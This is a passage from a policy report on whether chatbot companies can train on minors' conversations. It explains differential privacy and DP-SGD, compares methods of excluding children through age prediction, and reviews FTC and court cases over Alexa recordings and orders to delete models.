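Here Pr means probability, and e is about 2.718. Including a child's record can therefore make any result at most e^ε times as likely as it would be without it, apart from the small allowance δ. The result might be a model that completes "my brother callum", or one that assigns unusually high probability to her message. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise. Engineers set δ well below one divided by the number of people in the data, as *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. With a large δ, a method could satisfy the definition while fully exposing an occasional record.

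Suppose ε is 2 and δ is small enough to ignore. An attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a company trained on a particular record, so the odds are 1 to 99. Studying the model can multiply those odds by at most e², or about 7.4, which raises the probability to about 7%. If the attacker had started at 50%, the limit would be about 88%. These limits apply even to an attacker who has every other record in the dataset. An ε of 2 therefore allows a substantial leak in the worst case, although real attacks usually fall well short of the limit.

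The guarantee is more useful than a memorization test in two ways. First, nothing done to the finished model can weaken it unless someone goes back to the data. This covers prompts that researchers haven't invented yet and later fine-tuning on unrelated text, which can expose memorized passages in ordinary models. Second, researchers can add up the privacy loss from repeated use of the same data. If a company trains a new model on the same chats every three months, each time with ε = 2, the simple total after a year is 8. The attacker who started at 1% could then reach about 97%.

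### DP-SGD, step by step

Models normally learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which software repeatedly takes a batch of examples and adjusts the weights to fit them better. The usual private version is DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. It changes the procedure as follows:

1. Software draws a random batch of examples.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each example. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that gives the direction and size of the change that would make the model fit that example better.
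3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length, C. (The length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers.) If C is 1 and a message produces a gradient of length 5, the software divides every number in it by 5. It leaves gradients shorter than C alone.
4. It adds the clipped gradients together, then adds random noise to the total for each weight. The noise comes from a bell curve whose spread is C multiplied by a number σ. The software divides the result by the batch size and updates the weights.
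5. A program called a privacy accountant calculates the total ε so far from σ, the batch size and the number of steps. The engineers plan the run so that the total stays within their limit.

Clipping limits how much any example, however strange, can contribute to one training step to a fixed amount, C. The noise then makes it hard to tell whether any one example was used. If 10,000 examples in a batch all push the model towards the same spelling rule, their combined contribution is far larger than the noise, but one girl's message contributes at most C, which the noise can hide. Choosing batches at random also helps, because an attacker can't tell which steps used her message.

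### One message or one child

Differential privacy protects a "record", and engineers decide what counts as one. It could be a fixed length of text, a whole conversation, or everything from one user. Two companies can therefore both report ε = 2 and offer very different protection.

Suppose the guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. A teenager who exchanges that much text with a chatbot each day contributes 50 sequences in 50 days. The simplest way to bound what the model reveals about all 50 is to multiply ε by 50, which raises it from 2 to 100. The attacker's odds could then rise by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits. The model may still not expose her, but the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Protection is therefore weakest for teenagers who confide in a chatbot every night, who also have the most to lose from exposure.

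The remedy is to define D and D′ as datasets that differ by everything one user wrote. In DP-SGD, the software combines all of a user's gradients in a batch before clipping them, so a user who wrote 5,000 messages can influence a step no more than a user who wrote one. A guarantee with an ε of 2 then applies to the user's entire history.

To do this, a company has to know which chats came from the same person, so it needs the same kind of coded link between chats and accounts that it needs for handling withdrawals of consent. A teenager with two accounts would still count as two people.

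Even this guarantee covers only what one user contributes. Callum never used the chatbot, but if his sister and six of his classmates write to it about the fight, he appears in seven users' data. The simple bound on his privacy loss is then seven times ε, or 14 if ε is 2.

### VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights, using the differentially private method DP-SGD from the start instead of adding it at the fine-tuning stage. *VaultGemma* (2025) gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion.

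The unit of protection is one sequence of 1,024 tokens. The developers sampled some documents up to seven times, and they state that the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units, so the simple bound for text that appears seven times is 14. Sequences were a reasonable unit for web pages, code and science articles, which aren't neatly sorted by author, but they would be a poor one for chats, because chats are already sorted that way.

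To test memorization, the developers gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of roughly a million training samples and checked whether it reproduced the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. They detected no copies of either kind, whereas all the earlier Gemma models that Google had trained without differential privacy showed some memorization. The test would have missed shorter private details and looser paraphrases.

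Differential privacy greatly reduced VaultGemma's quality. The table gives scores out of 100 for VaultGemma, for a Gemma model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and for the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
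| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

VaultGemma's developers put it about five years behind models trained without differential privacy. Gemma 3 benefited from newer training methods, so the table somewhat overstates how much differential privacy reduces performance. Ramesh and colleagues made a fairer comparison between VaultGemma and Gemma 2, which trained on the same mixture of data but has twice as many weights. When each model wrote encyclopedia articles on science topics, 50.3% of Gemma 2's factual claims were correct, compared with 39.5% of VaultGemma's.

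A chatbot company could instead train on public text in the ordinary way and apply differential privacy only when it trains on users' chats. The guarantee would cover only the chats, but those are what families are worried about.

This harms a model's performance less, but still considerably. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on articles it hadn't seen, including some about recent AI products, and checked the factual claims it then made about those products. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of the claims were correct. That fell to 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8, slightly below the 32.9% for a model that had never trained on the articles. The private models often did better on a common measure of how well they predicted text, so a company that checked only that measure could miss the extra errors. In a homework chatbot, those errors would also harm the children using it.

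Other tests had similar results. In Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' experiments on student essays and medical cases, differential privacy brought memorization close to the level of an untrained model only when most of the gains from fine-tuning were lost. Szep and colleagues had better results on hospital reports, where differential privacy cut one measure of leaked names by over 60%, but they found training with it unstable. In *DP-SelFT*, Wu (2026) proposes a method that reduces the performance loss by changing only selected parts of a model, and describes the gap that remains with existing methods as substantial.

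### Protecting whole users

Researchers have trained language models with privacy guarantees that cover whole users, but mostly on a smaller scale. Since about 2022, Google has trained the small models that suggest the next word on its phone keyboard this way, counting each device as one user. For larger models, *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (Lynn Chua and colleagues, 2024) compares limiting how many examples each user contributes and multiplying ε accordingly with clipping each user's combined gradient.

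Zachary Charles and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Learning with User-Level Differential Privacy Under Fixed Compute Budgets* (2025), using models with hundreds of millions of weights and data from hundreds of thousands of users. Sampling and clipping whole users generally worked better when each user's examples were varied, as teenagers' chats certainly are, ranging from chemistry to break-ups. This method's advantage was greatest when the privacy guarantee was strict or a lot of computing power was available.

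The method therefore works, but nobody seems to have shown that it can produce a competitive chatbot. Many recent papers still protect smaller units. Ramesh and colleagues protected sequences of 512 tokens, and *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) protects single prompts, as its title indicates. A large chatbot company has an advantage over these researchers because it has hundreds of millions of users, and the noise matters less when more people contribute to each step. A company that trained only on teenagers whose parents had specifically consented would have far fewer contributors, so with stricter consent, strong differential privacy could degrade the model more.

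A parent or regulator who hears that a company uses differential privacy should therefore ask what ε and δ are, whether the guarantee covers a single message or all of a user's messages, and whether ε covers one model or every model trained on the same chats.

### What differential privacy leaves untouched

Differential privacy limits what someone can learn from the finished model, but it doesn't protect the conversations the company collects and stores. A contractor can still read them, a thief can steal them, and a court can order the company to hand them over. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) cites reports that Google Search had indexed users' conversations with ChatGPT and about 370,000 with Grok, an exposure that adding noise during training would not have prevented.

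Differential privacy doesn't replace consent. A low ε addresses the fear that the model will repeat what a child wrote, but her family may still object to a company profiting from her chats, even if nobody could ever trace the model back to her.

A company can also learn a great deal about children as a group. Suppose 100,000 lonely 13-year-olds stay online longer when a chatbot tells them it missed them. A model can learn this pattern even with a very strict ε, because the pattern would be the same without any one of them. The company could then use the pattern on a 13-year-old whose parents had refused to let it train on her chats. Differential privacy permits this because it is meant to let people learn about a population without learning about its individual members. Only limits on how a company may use a model, like those in the safety-only scheme, can prevent this use.

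### Noise and the rare cases

Safety teams often care most about unusual messages, such as a new slang word for an overdose or the indirect way a frightened child describes abuse. Differential privacy protects these messages by limiting how much any single training example can influence the model, which also makes them hard to learn.

Suppose only one girl describes her eating disorder in a particular way, and a classifier trained without her messages would have a 1% chance of recognising the description. If the company trains with a user-level ε of 2 and a negligible δ, including her messages can raise that chance to at most about 7.4%. This limit follows from the definition of differential privacy, so it holds for any algorithm that meets the guarantee. If ten teenagers use the same description, the bound becomes so loose that it no longer prevents the classifier from learning the description.

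In practice, learning may take many more than ten. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and varied how often each fact appeared. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass over 15 passes through the data. With ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. With ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts, even those it had seen 900 times in total. Noise does more damage when the model and dataset are small, as they were here, so a company with millions of users should do better. But its model could still easily fail to learn a danger sign that only a few dozen teenagers use.

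Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose a penalty in *TRAP* that might preserve more of these cases. They split the data in half and train a reference model on one half and the main model on the other. During training, they penalise the main model whenever it gives a word much more probability than the reference model does. A phone number appears in only one half, so the penalty makes the model less likely to store it. A slang word that 40 teenagers use would probably appear in both halves, and the model could still learn it. In their tests, the penalty removed most memorization with little loss of quality. But it offers no mathematical guarantee, and they didn't test it against attackers who adapt to it.

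A company could also train a self-harm classifier on harmless and dangerous messages from different sources. Harmless messages are common, so the classifier could learn from users' own messages under a strict user-level differential privacy guarantee. For the rare and dangerous messages, the company could use examples written by specialists, or by teenagers who had agreed to take part in a study.

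## Whether minors' conversations can be left out without profiling children

Leaving minors' conversations out of the training set would protect minors more reliably than removing names or adding noise, because a model can't memorize a conversation it was never trained on. But the company first has to work out which conversations are with minors.

### Five methods of exclusion

| Method | New data the company needs | Minors it misses | Adults it wrongly excludes |
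|---|---|---|---|
| Stated age | A birth date | Those who give a false one | Very few |
| Child accounts | A record linking a child to a parent | Those whose parents never set one up, or who use an adult's account | Almost none |
| Identity checks | A face picture or an identity document from every user, adults included | Those who use an account that an adult has verified | Those who have no document or refuse to show one |
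| Age prediction | An estimate based on each user's behaviour | Those who behave like adults | Those who behave like teenagers |
| Filtering by content | A judgment about each conversation | Those who don't mention school or anything else typical of their age | Parents, teachers and students |

Asking for a birth date is the least intrusive method, but a minimum age gives younger children a reason to lie. Identity checks are more intrusive. A company doesn't know in advance which users are minors, so it would have to collect faces or documents from a very large number of adults to find a much smaller number of minors.

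Filtering by content works even for people who haven't signed in. But the filter classifies each conversation separately, so it might remove a 12-year-old's message about her volcano worksheet and keep her question the next day about acne. It might also remove a message from a mother who wants help with her son's worksheet. Age prediction avoids some of these mistakes by using everything the company knows about an account, which also makes it more intrusive.

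### How OpenAI predicts age

OpenAI's system estimates a user's age from the general topics they discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how long it has existed, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. The estimate can override the birth date the user gave at sign-up. It can also change, so an account may move into the teen version after months in the adult one. When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, it defaults to the safer version, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*.

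An adult whom OpenAI moves into the teen version this way gets an email and can correct the mistake through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or, in some countries, both. Persona deletes them within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes frustrated adults who felt that having to verify their age to leave the teen version invaded their privacy.

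OpenAI acknowledges that the system is "not perfect" but gives no error rates in these documents. The only public figure comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. At times the system reportedly classed about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would put about 12 million minors in the adult version. The report dates from early 2026, and OpenAI may have improved the system since. The report also doesn't give a figure for how often adults were classed as minors. Without one, the 12% is hard to judge, because a system could catch every minor by classing everyone as a minor.

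### Whether a predicted minor's chats stay in training

OpenAI apparently responds differently to users it predicts are minors but doesn't exclude their chats from training. Its page on age prediction describes training as a separate setting that users can change themselves. *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, OpenAI's table comparing the adult and teen versions, covers topics including adverts, health data and web search, but not training.

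An August 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* listed the default training setting for teenagers with a linked parent as "Off". Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* described it as enabled in September, and OpenAI's November instructions also list it as on. OpenAI may have changed the default or corrected an error. A parent who read the August version and left the setting alone has reason to check it again.

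OpenAI already shows no adverts to accounts it predicts belong to minors. It could use the same prediction to exclude those accounts' conversations from training, which would require no new information about anyone.

### Independent tests of age prediction

No one outside OpenAI seems to have measured how accurate its system is, but researchers have tested how well other models spot minors from text alone. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, used 8,328 synthetic conversations in Chinese. They built some from anonymised requests for emotional support and others from school textbooks and adult exam syllabuses. In the 1,665 test conversations, half of them from minors, nobody stated an age or a school year. A model had to rely on hints such as a parent's rules or an exam timetable. The researchers also made the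 adults' conversations resemble minors'.

A small Gemini model with plain instructions identified 88% of the minors in a test, and 83% of the people it labelled as minors were minors. The researchers then built a system around the same model, adding detailed rules, similar past cases and a requirement to quote evidence. This system identified 90% of the minors, and 94% of the people it labelled as minors were minors. Half the test conversations came from adults, so these results imply that the plain model wrongly flagged about 18% of adults and the full system about 6%.

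Fifty adult volunteers tried the task on 40 of the conversations, a selection that favoured difficult ones, and were right 73% of the time. On borderline cases they were right 55% of the time, only slightly better than guessing.

Real users may be harder to classify than invented ones, although a newer and larger model than the one in this test would probably do better. Results from real children are less encouraging. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested models on speech from 250 pupils in MyST, a collection of 8- to 11-year-olds talking to a science tutor. Gemini and GPT-4o each estimated that more than half of these children were over 13 when given transcripts, but the error rates fell to 11.6% and 2.5% when the models were given recordings of the same speech. A voice assistant that turns speech into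 text before estimating age therefore loses some of the best evidence. Estimates were also worse for short transcripts. Gemini's average estimate was 11.3 years from 30 seconds of speech and 16.2 years from six seconds.

These models are also fairly old, but the study found two problems that a better model wouldn't necessarily solve. One appeared in a separate test, where the researchers asked Gemini about each of 28 children aged 5 to 10 three times under each of nine kinds of background noise. Only 6.1% of its answers wrongly put a child over 13, but 68% of the children got at least one wrong answer. A company that checks every conversation separately would have the same difficulty, because a few mistakes across a girl's hundred conversations would put some of her words in the training set. It should decide by account, and leave out all of a user's chats once it thinks the user is a minor.

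The other problem was that errors went unnoticed. For a while, a software fault garbled the recordings before they reached Gemini. Gemini still produced confident estimates, averaging 36.8 years for children whose average age was 7.4, and no error message appeared. A similar fault in a training filter could last even longer, because teenagers may notice when they are given the adult version of a chatbot but can't tell whether their chats are in a training set. The company would have to keep testing the filter on accounts whose owners' ages it knows.

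### An example with a million accounts

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 accounts and 10% of them belong to minors. The company's software correctly identifies 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults as minors. These rates are invented but close to the best result Zhang and colleagues achieved.

The company excludes 90,000 minors and misses 10,000. It also excludes 45,000 of the 900,000 adults, so a third of the excluded accounts belong to adults. Minors hold only about 1.2% of the 865,000 accounts that remain, but the company still trains on the conversations of those 10,000 minors.

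Age prediction software usually gives each account a score, and the company chooses the cut-off above which it treats the account as a minor's. A stricter, lower cut-off catches more minors but also wrongly flags more adults. The table compares the original example with a looser and a stricter cut-off, again with invented rates.

| Cut-off | Minors caught | Adults flagged | Minors missed | Adults excluded | Minors' share of remaining accounts |
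|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 75% | 1% | 25,000 | 9,000 | 2.7% |
| Original | 90% | 5% | 10,000 | 45,000 | 1.2% |
| Stricter | 97% | 20% | 3,000 | 180,000 | 0.4% |

If the company moves from the looser cut-off to the original one, it excludes between two and three more adults for each extra minor, and if it then moves to the stricter one, it excludes about 19 more adults for each extra minor.

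That may still be a good trade-off. An adult mistakenly placed in the teen version gets restricted answers and may have to send a selfie to prove her age, but she wouldn't notice if the company left her chats out of training. A company could therefore use the same score with two cut-offs, a moderate one for choosing how the chatbot replies and a stricter one for training. In the stricter example, it could still train on chats from 720,000 adults.

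However, the mistakes would affect some groups more than others. The excluded adults would include many university students and others who write or live somewhat like teenagers, so the model might serve them a little worse. The software would tend to miss minors with unusually adult lives. Zhang and colleagues' system treats a stable adult responsibility as strong evidence that someone is an adult, so it might mistake a 15-year-old who looks after her sick mother for an adult, and her conversations could be among the most sensitive in the training set.

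### What else ordinary text reveals

Messages that reveal a user's age can also reveal many other personal traits. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the first broad study of language models inferring such traits from text, found that anonymising the text did not reliably prevent these inferences.

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) tested this on the full ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 adults in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The researchers removed every message that their software flagged as stating a fact such as the user's age or gender, then asked an open model to infer those facts from the rest. They scored the model with F1, which combines how many of the true cases it finds with how often its answers are right. A perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51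 for age, which was divided into four groups.

Many of the errors followed stereotypes. The model classified half of the women as men, often because they asked about technical subjects, and placed no one over 45 in the right age group, partly because it treated an interest in anything modern as a sign of youth. Telling a 15-year-old from a 30-year-old may be easier than telling a 30-year-old from a 40-year-old, since mentions of school provide plenty of clues. But software that relies on similar stereotypes could still mistake a 40-year-old gamer for a teenager.

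Age also took the most text to infer. When the model settled on the right country or gender, it typically needed only the first 5% of a user's history, but for age it typically needed 70%. A company may therefore have enough text to infer several other things about a user long before it can estimate her age.

Those other things can include income and health. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) inferred eight traits, such as age, income and occupation, from synthetic histories of online posts and was right 86.7% of the time. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied health, religion and money troubles. Five recent models wrote routine messages, such as hotel bookings, for invented users whose stored records pointed to one sensitive trait. Another model then read only the message and made three guesses at the trait.

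Even when instructed to protect the user's privacy, the models revealed the trait in 16% to 37% of cases. The researchers sampled five messages per case, counted the case if any of the five revealed the trait, and subtracted lucky guesses. Most of the revealing messages never named the trait. For example, a request for a small fridge for medicine suggests diabetes. Because the models wrote these messages, a company that deleted a girl's words from its training data but kept the chatbot's replies might still keep evidence of her illness.

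### The circularity of exclusion

A company that predicts age to keep minors' conversations out of training has to analyse those conversations and infer how old the writer is. That is profiling, but if the company estimates age only to protect children, it is not the commercial kind that the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child wants governments to prohibit. However, once the company has labelled an account as a 14-year-old's, another team at the company could use the label to sell the child something.

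Better predictions can also require a fuller profile. For each conversation, the system that Zhang and colleagues built records what the speaker wants, how she describes herself, and her habits and daily routine, with quotations as evidence. Requiring these quotations raised the share of minors it identified from 86% to 90%. The quotations would also help a reviewer check a disputed decision, but they add personal detail to the speaker's profile. The researchers warn against inferring age without a reason, and they built a separate step that decides whether to infer it. A training filter can't use that safeguard because it has to classify every account.

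Building the predictor creates a second circular problem. Software learns to recognise minors from examples labelled by age, so a company that refuses to train on minors' conversations might have to train on some of them to find the rest. The evidence suggests that it can partly avoid this. The plain Gemini model identified 88% of minors without any labelled examples, although it wrongly flagged far more adults than the full system, which could look up similar cases among 5,830 labelled conversations. Those conversations were synthetic, so a company could build a similar system without using real minors' chats.

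Testing the predictor without data from real minors is harder. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their invented conversations can't show how well the system would work on a real platform. To discover that transcripts made children look like teenagers, Stewart and colleagues needed recordings of real pupils whose approximate ages they knew. A company could recruit volunteers for such tests, but few of the children it most needs to detect will volunteer, because they gave a false birth year and their parents may not know about the account.

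The objection that excluding children's chats requires profiling children is weaker than it looks, at least for OpenAI, which already predicts its users' ages to decide how ChatGPT should answer them. Training on a child's chats wouldn't spare her this profiling, so OpenAI can't reasonably use it as a reason to keep them in. The objection has more force against a company that would build an age predictor only to clean its training data. There may soon be fewer such companies, because under Adam's Law in California, a company that doesn't determine its users' ages will have to treat everyone's data as a minor's.

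### Remedies

A company could train only on accounts that it is fairly sure belong to adults. The system by Zhang and colleagues does the opposite, treating a speaker as an adult when there is too little evidence to decide. Excluding uncertain accounts would protect a minor who has just opened an account, whose chats might otherwise enter training before the software has enough text to recognise that she is a minor. But the company would still have to predict everyone's age, and it would have a reason to watch new users more closely so that it could start using their chats.

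A developer could instead train only on conversations with adults who have proved their age. At OpenAI this would currently produce an odd sample. ChatGPT's age setting doesn't offer verification to accounts already classified as adult, so the verified group probably contains many adults whom the system misclassified as teenagers.

The company could also keep only a "do not train" label and delete the score and the evidence behind it. This would stop other teams from using the details, and Persona already deletes selfies and documents in a similar way. But the company would find it harder to explain a mistake to the user or an auditor. And if it keeps the conversations, deleting the score and evidence achieves little, because anyone with access can run another model over the text and infer the user's age again, along with her health. The company would also have to delete the excluded conversations,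 or at least restrict access to them.

King and colleagues favour an opt-in for users of every age, but this wouldn't exclude minors by itself. If 5% of adults and 5% of minors in the example agreed, the group would contain 45,000 adults and 5,000 minors, so minors would still make up 10% of it.

However, the company would then need to check the ages of only those 50,000 people, and it could use an identity check instead of studying their behaviour. If the check caught 95% of the minors, 250 would remain, compared with 10,000 in the original example. The company would not need to verify or guess the ages of the other 950,000 users for training.

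Asking first makes the training set much smaller, with at most 45,000 adults instead of 855,000, and probably fewer once some of them refuse to show a document. A company that already predicts ages for safety can protect most minors sooner and more cheaply by excluding every account it suspects is a minor's from training. For a company that doesn't predict ages, asking first seems better, because the company can then leave minors out without profiling the people who said no.

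## Whether unlawful training can be undone: Alexa and the deletion orders

If a company fails to keep minors' conversations out of training, a regulator may not find out until years later, after the company has built several models with that data. The most detailed US case concerns Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Amazon paid a penalty and had to delete some children's data, but it kept the models it had trained. In other cases, the FTC made companies destroy their models.

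### What Amazon told parents

In May 2018 Amazon launched an Echo Dot smart speaker for children, along with a service that let parents control what their children could do with Alexa. Parents set up a profile with their child's name, birth date and gender, and more than 800,000 children under 13 had one. The US Department of Justice sued Amazon in May 2023, and these details come from its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023). They are allegations, because Amazon settled without admitting or denying them.

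When a child says "Alexa" and asks for something, Amazon saves a recording and a written transcript. It told parents that they could delete their children's recordings "at any time". But by default it kept recordings and transcripts forever, even if a child hadn't used their profile for years. In September 2019, two months after the FTC first demanded information, Amazon added an option to delete recordings automatically after three or 18 months but left the default unchanged.

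Until mid-2019, Amazon erased only the audio when a parent asked it to delete a recording. It kept the transcript and went on using it to improve its products. The parent had no way to notice, because the "play" button and the text both disappeared from the screen.

Children's advocates had found a similar problem in a filmed test before the government sued. A child told Alexa to remember her walnut allergy, and an adult then tried to delete everything she had said. When the child asked Alexa what it remembered, it still mentioned the walnuts, Courthouse News Service reported. Amazon replied that the product complied with COPPA.

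Amazon also failed to delete some location data from the Alexa app, which adults used as well as children. It discovered the fault in February 2018, recorded it as fixed that October, and learned in April 2019 that it wasn't. New deletion errors kept turning up until early 2022. Meanwhile, employees regularly used the undeleted data to improve Alexa. If a company this large struggles to find every stored copy of its users' data, it will have even more trouble removing what a model has learned from that data.

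### Why Amazon wanted the recordings

Amazon said it kept children's recordings to answer their requests, let parents review the recordings, and improve Alexa's speech recognition. The government replied that answering a request takes a few seconds, and that the other two purposes don't require keeping recordings forever. The government called children's recordings "a valuable data bank for training the Alexa algorithm" because children speak differently from adults.

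The training benefit is plausible, as the *KIRA* tests on children's speech showed, but Amazon could have used recordings from families it had recruited.

The government objected that Amazon kept children's recordings longer than necessary, kept transcripts after parents had asked for deletion, and misled parents about both. It didn't argue that training on children's recordings is always illegal. Samuel Levine, who led consumer protection at the FTC, went further in the FTC's announcement, saying that COPPA doesn't let companies keep children's data forever, and "certainly not to train their algorithms". Because Amazon settled, no court decided how long a company may keep a child's recording for training if it has told the child's parents that it will.

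Amazon denied breaking the law. It said that it had discussed its approach with the FTC before launching the children's service, and that it required verifiable parental consent. Parents could also choose not to have recordings saved. Amazon said it kept recordings until parents deleted them, partly so that parents could see how their children used Alexa and partly "to provide and improve our services". The second reason is in dispute, and Amazon didn't explain in its statement why improving Alexa required keeping a recording indefinitely.

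### What the order left alone

The terms are in the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023), signed on 19 July 2023. Amazon had to pay $25 million, or roughly $31 for each child's profile. According to the complaint, Amazon's annual revenue was more than $380 billion, so the penalty equaled about 35 minutes of revenue.

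Amazon also had to find children's profiles that nobody had used for 18 months. It must delete the personal information in each profile within 90 days of finding it, unless the parent asks to keep the information or the child starts using the profile again. It must also carry out parents' deletion requests.

After Amazon processes a deletion, the order bars it from using the deleted information "for the creation or improvement of any Data Product", a term that includes any model. But Amazon may keep using any data product it created before it processed the deletion. If it finished a speech model on Sunday and processed a parent's deletion request on Monday, it could keep the model.

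The exception seems to protect even models trained on transcripts that Amazon had told parents it had deleted. Suppose a mother deleted her son's recordings in 2018, but Amazon kept the transcripts and trained a model on them in early 2019. If Amazon properly processed the deletion only later, it may keep the model because the training came first.

The ban on future use is also narrow. Amazon can't train on a recording it has fully deleted, so the ban matters mainly when a copy survives. If a child still uses her profile and her parent hasn't asked for deletion, the order doesn't stop Amazon from training on her recordings, although COPPA's limit on retention still applies. Amazon could probably also keep a transcript after removing everything that links it to a child, because the order covers only identifiable information.

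The ban also has a drafting slip, since it refers to deletions under the section on public notices when the intended section is evidently the one on deletion requests. The intention is clear enough because the FTC, in its advice to other businesses, describes the ban as covering data that customers have asked Amazon to delete.

The order requires an Amazon vice-president to certify compliance every year for ten years, and Amazon must keep records of deletion requests. It also requires a 20-year privacy programme with regular risk assessments, but that programme covers only location data, not children's voices.

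### Other voice assistants and connected toys

Most other cases about voice assistants and toys dealt with accidental recording, missing consent or poor security.

| Case | Did it concern minors? | Did it concern training? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families' suit over Alexa voiceprints (2019) | Yes | Only indirectly | Families withdrew it in December 2021 |
| *Garner v. Amazon* (2021) | No | Partly | Judge rejected the consumer-protection claims in March 2026 |
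| Siri recordings (2019) | One of the named plaintiffs was a minor | Partly | $95 million settlement |
| Google Assistant recordings (2019) | Partly | Mostly about accidental recording and adverts | $68 million settlement |
| VTech, maker of children's tablets (FTC, 2018) | Yes | No | $650,000 penalty |
| Apitor, maker of robot toys (FTC, 2025) | Yes | No | $500,000 penalty, suspended because the company couldn't pay |

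In the 2019 Alexa suit, parents alleged that Amazon stored their children's voiceprints without permission. The families' law firm, Keller Postman, says Amazon allegedly analysed the recordings for its own commercial benefit, which could include training. Amazon argued that the parents had agreed to take disputes to private arbitration and that this bound their children too. MediaPost's *Amazon And Families End Privacy Battle Over 'Voiceprint' Collection* reports that two courts rejected this argument because the children's claims didn't depend on their parents' contracts. The rulings may help other families whose children use a parent's device, but they help less in *Doe v. OpenAI*, where the children accepted the terms themselves. The Alexa families dropped their case before the judge decided whether they could represent other children, and the terms on which they did so are secret.

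*Garner* dealt with training more directly, though it involved adults. *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, found that Amazon had "clearly and repeatedly disclosed" that it kept Alexa data and used them to improve its services. The judge assumed that Amazon's promises about deletion had been misleading, but none of the plaintiffs claimed to have tried to delete anything. Their claim that Amazon had taken valuable voice data without paying also failed, because they offered no evidence that they had read the disclosures they called misleading. By May 2026 they were trying to revive the class claim, according to Law360's case tracker, *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al* (2021).

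A company can therefore often defend training on adults' data by showing that it disclosed this. The defense is weaker for children under 13, because COPPA limits how long a company may keep their data regardless of what it disclosed. FTC commissioner Christine Wilson wrote in her *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* (2023) that she voted to bring the Alexa case mainly because of the alleged COPPA violations.

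The plaintiffs in the Siri case alleged that outside contractors listened to private conversations and transcribed them to improve Siri, according to *Apple Agrees to Settle Siri User Privacy Claims For $95 Million*, a summary by their lawyers, Lowey Dannenberg. Apple denied wrongdoing and told MacRumors (2025) that it uses Siri data to improve Siri but has never used the data for marketing. In the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), Apple promised to confirm that it had permanently deleted individual Siri recordings from before October 2019. Deleting the recordings wouldn't remove anything a model had learned from them.

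The Google complaint mentioned minors among the people whose conversations Google sent for human review, according to PPC Land. But its main accusation, which Google denied, was that Google recorded people by accident and used the recordings to target adverts (Insurance Journal, *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million*, 2026). Claimants will receive between $2 and $56 each (Rijo, *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, 2026).

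The toy cases had less to do with training. The FTC accused VTech of collecting children's data without proper notice or consent and failing to secure it properly, problems that came to light after a hacker broke in. It accused Apitor of letting another company's software collect children's locations through its toy's app. Advocates raised training more directly in a 2016 complaint about My Friend Cayla, a talking doll. Cayla sent children's speech to Nuance, a speech technology company whose privacy policy let it use recordings to improve its own products. The FTC announced no case over the doll, but Germany's telecoms regulator banned it as a hidden listening device.

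### Everalbum and Kurbo

The FTC had required companies to destroy models before it settled with Amazon. One was Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company misled many users about whether it applied face recognition to their photos, and that it kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum also took millions of faces from users' photos, combined them with public collections, and used the result to develop face recognition that it sold to other businesses.

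The FTC's 2021 order made Everalbum delete the photos and videos of users who had closed their accounts, the face templates it had made without users' express consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, welcomed this because earlier settlements had let companies keep technology built with data they shouldn't have had. By then the company had renamed itself Paravision, and it said it had already released a new model trained without Ever users' photos.

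The Kurbo case is closer to this report's subject because the app's users were children. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, offered Kurbo to children as young as eight, who used it to record their food, exercise and weight. According to the government, the sign-up screen encouraged younger children to claim to be at least 13. Hundreds of them later changed their birth dates to show they were under 13, and were still able to use the app. In 2022 WW and Kurbo agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete data collected from children under 13 without proper parental consent, and destroy any models or algorithms built with that data.

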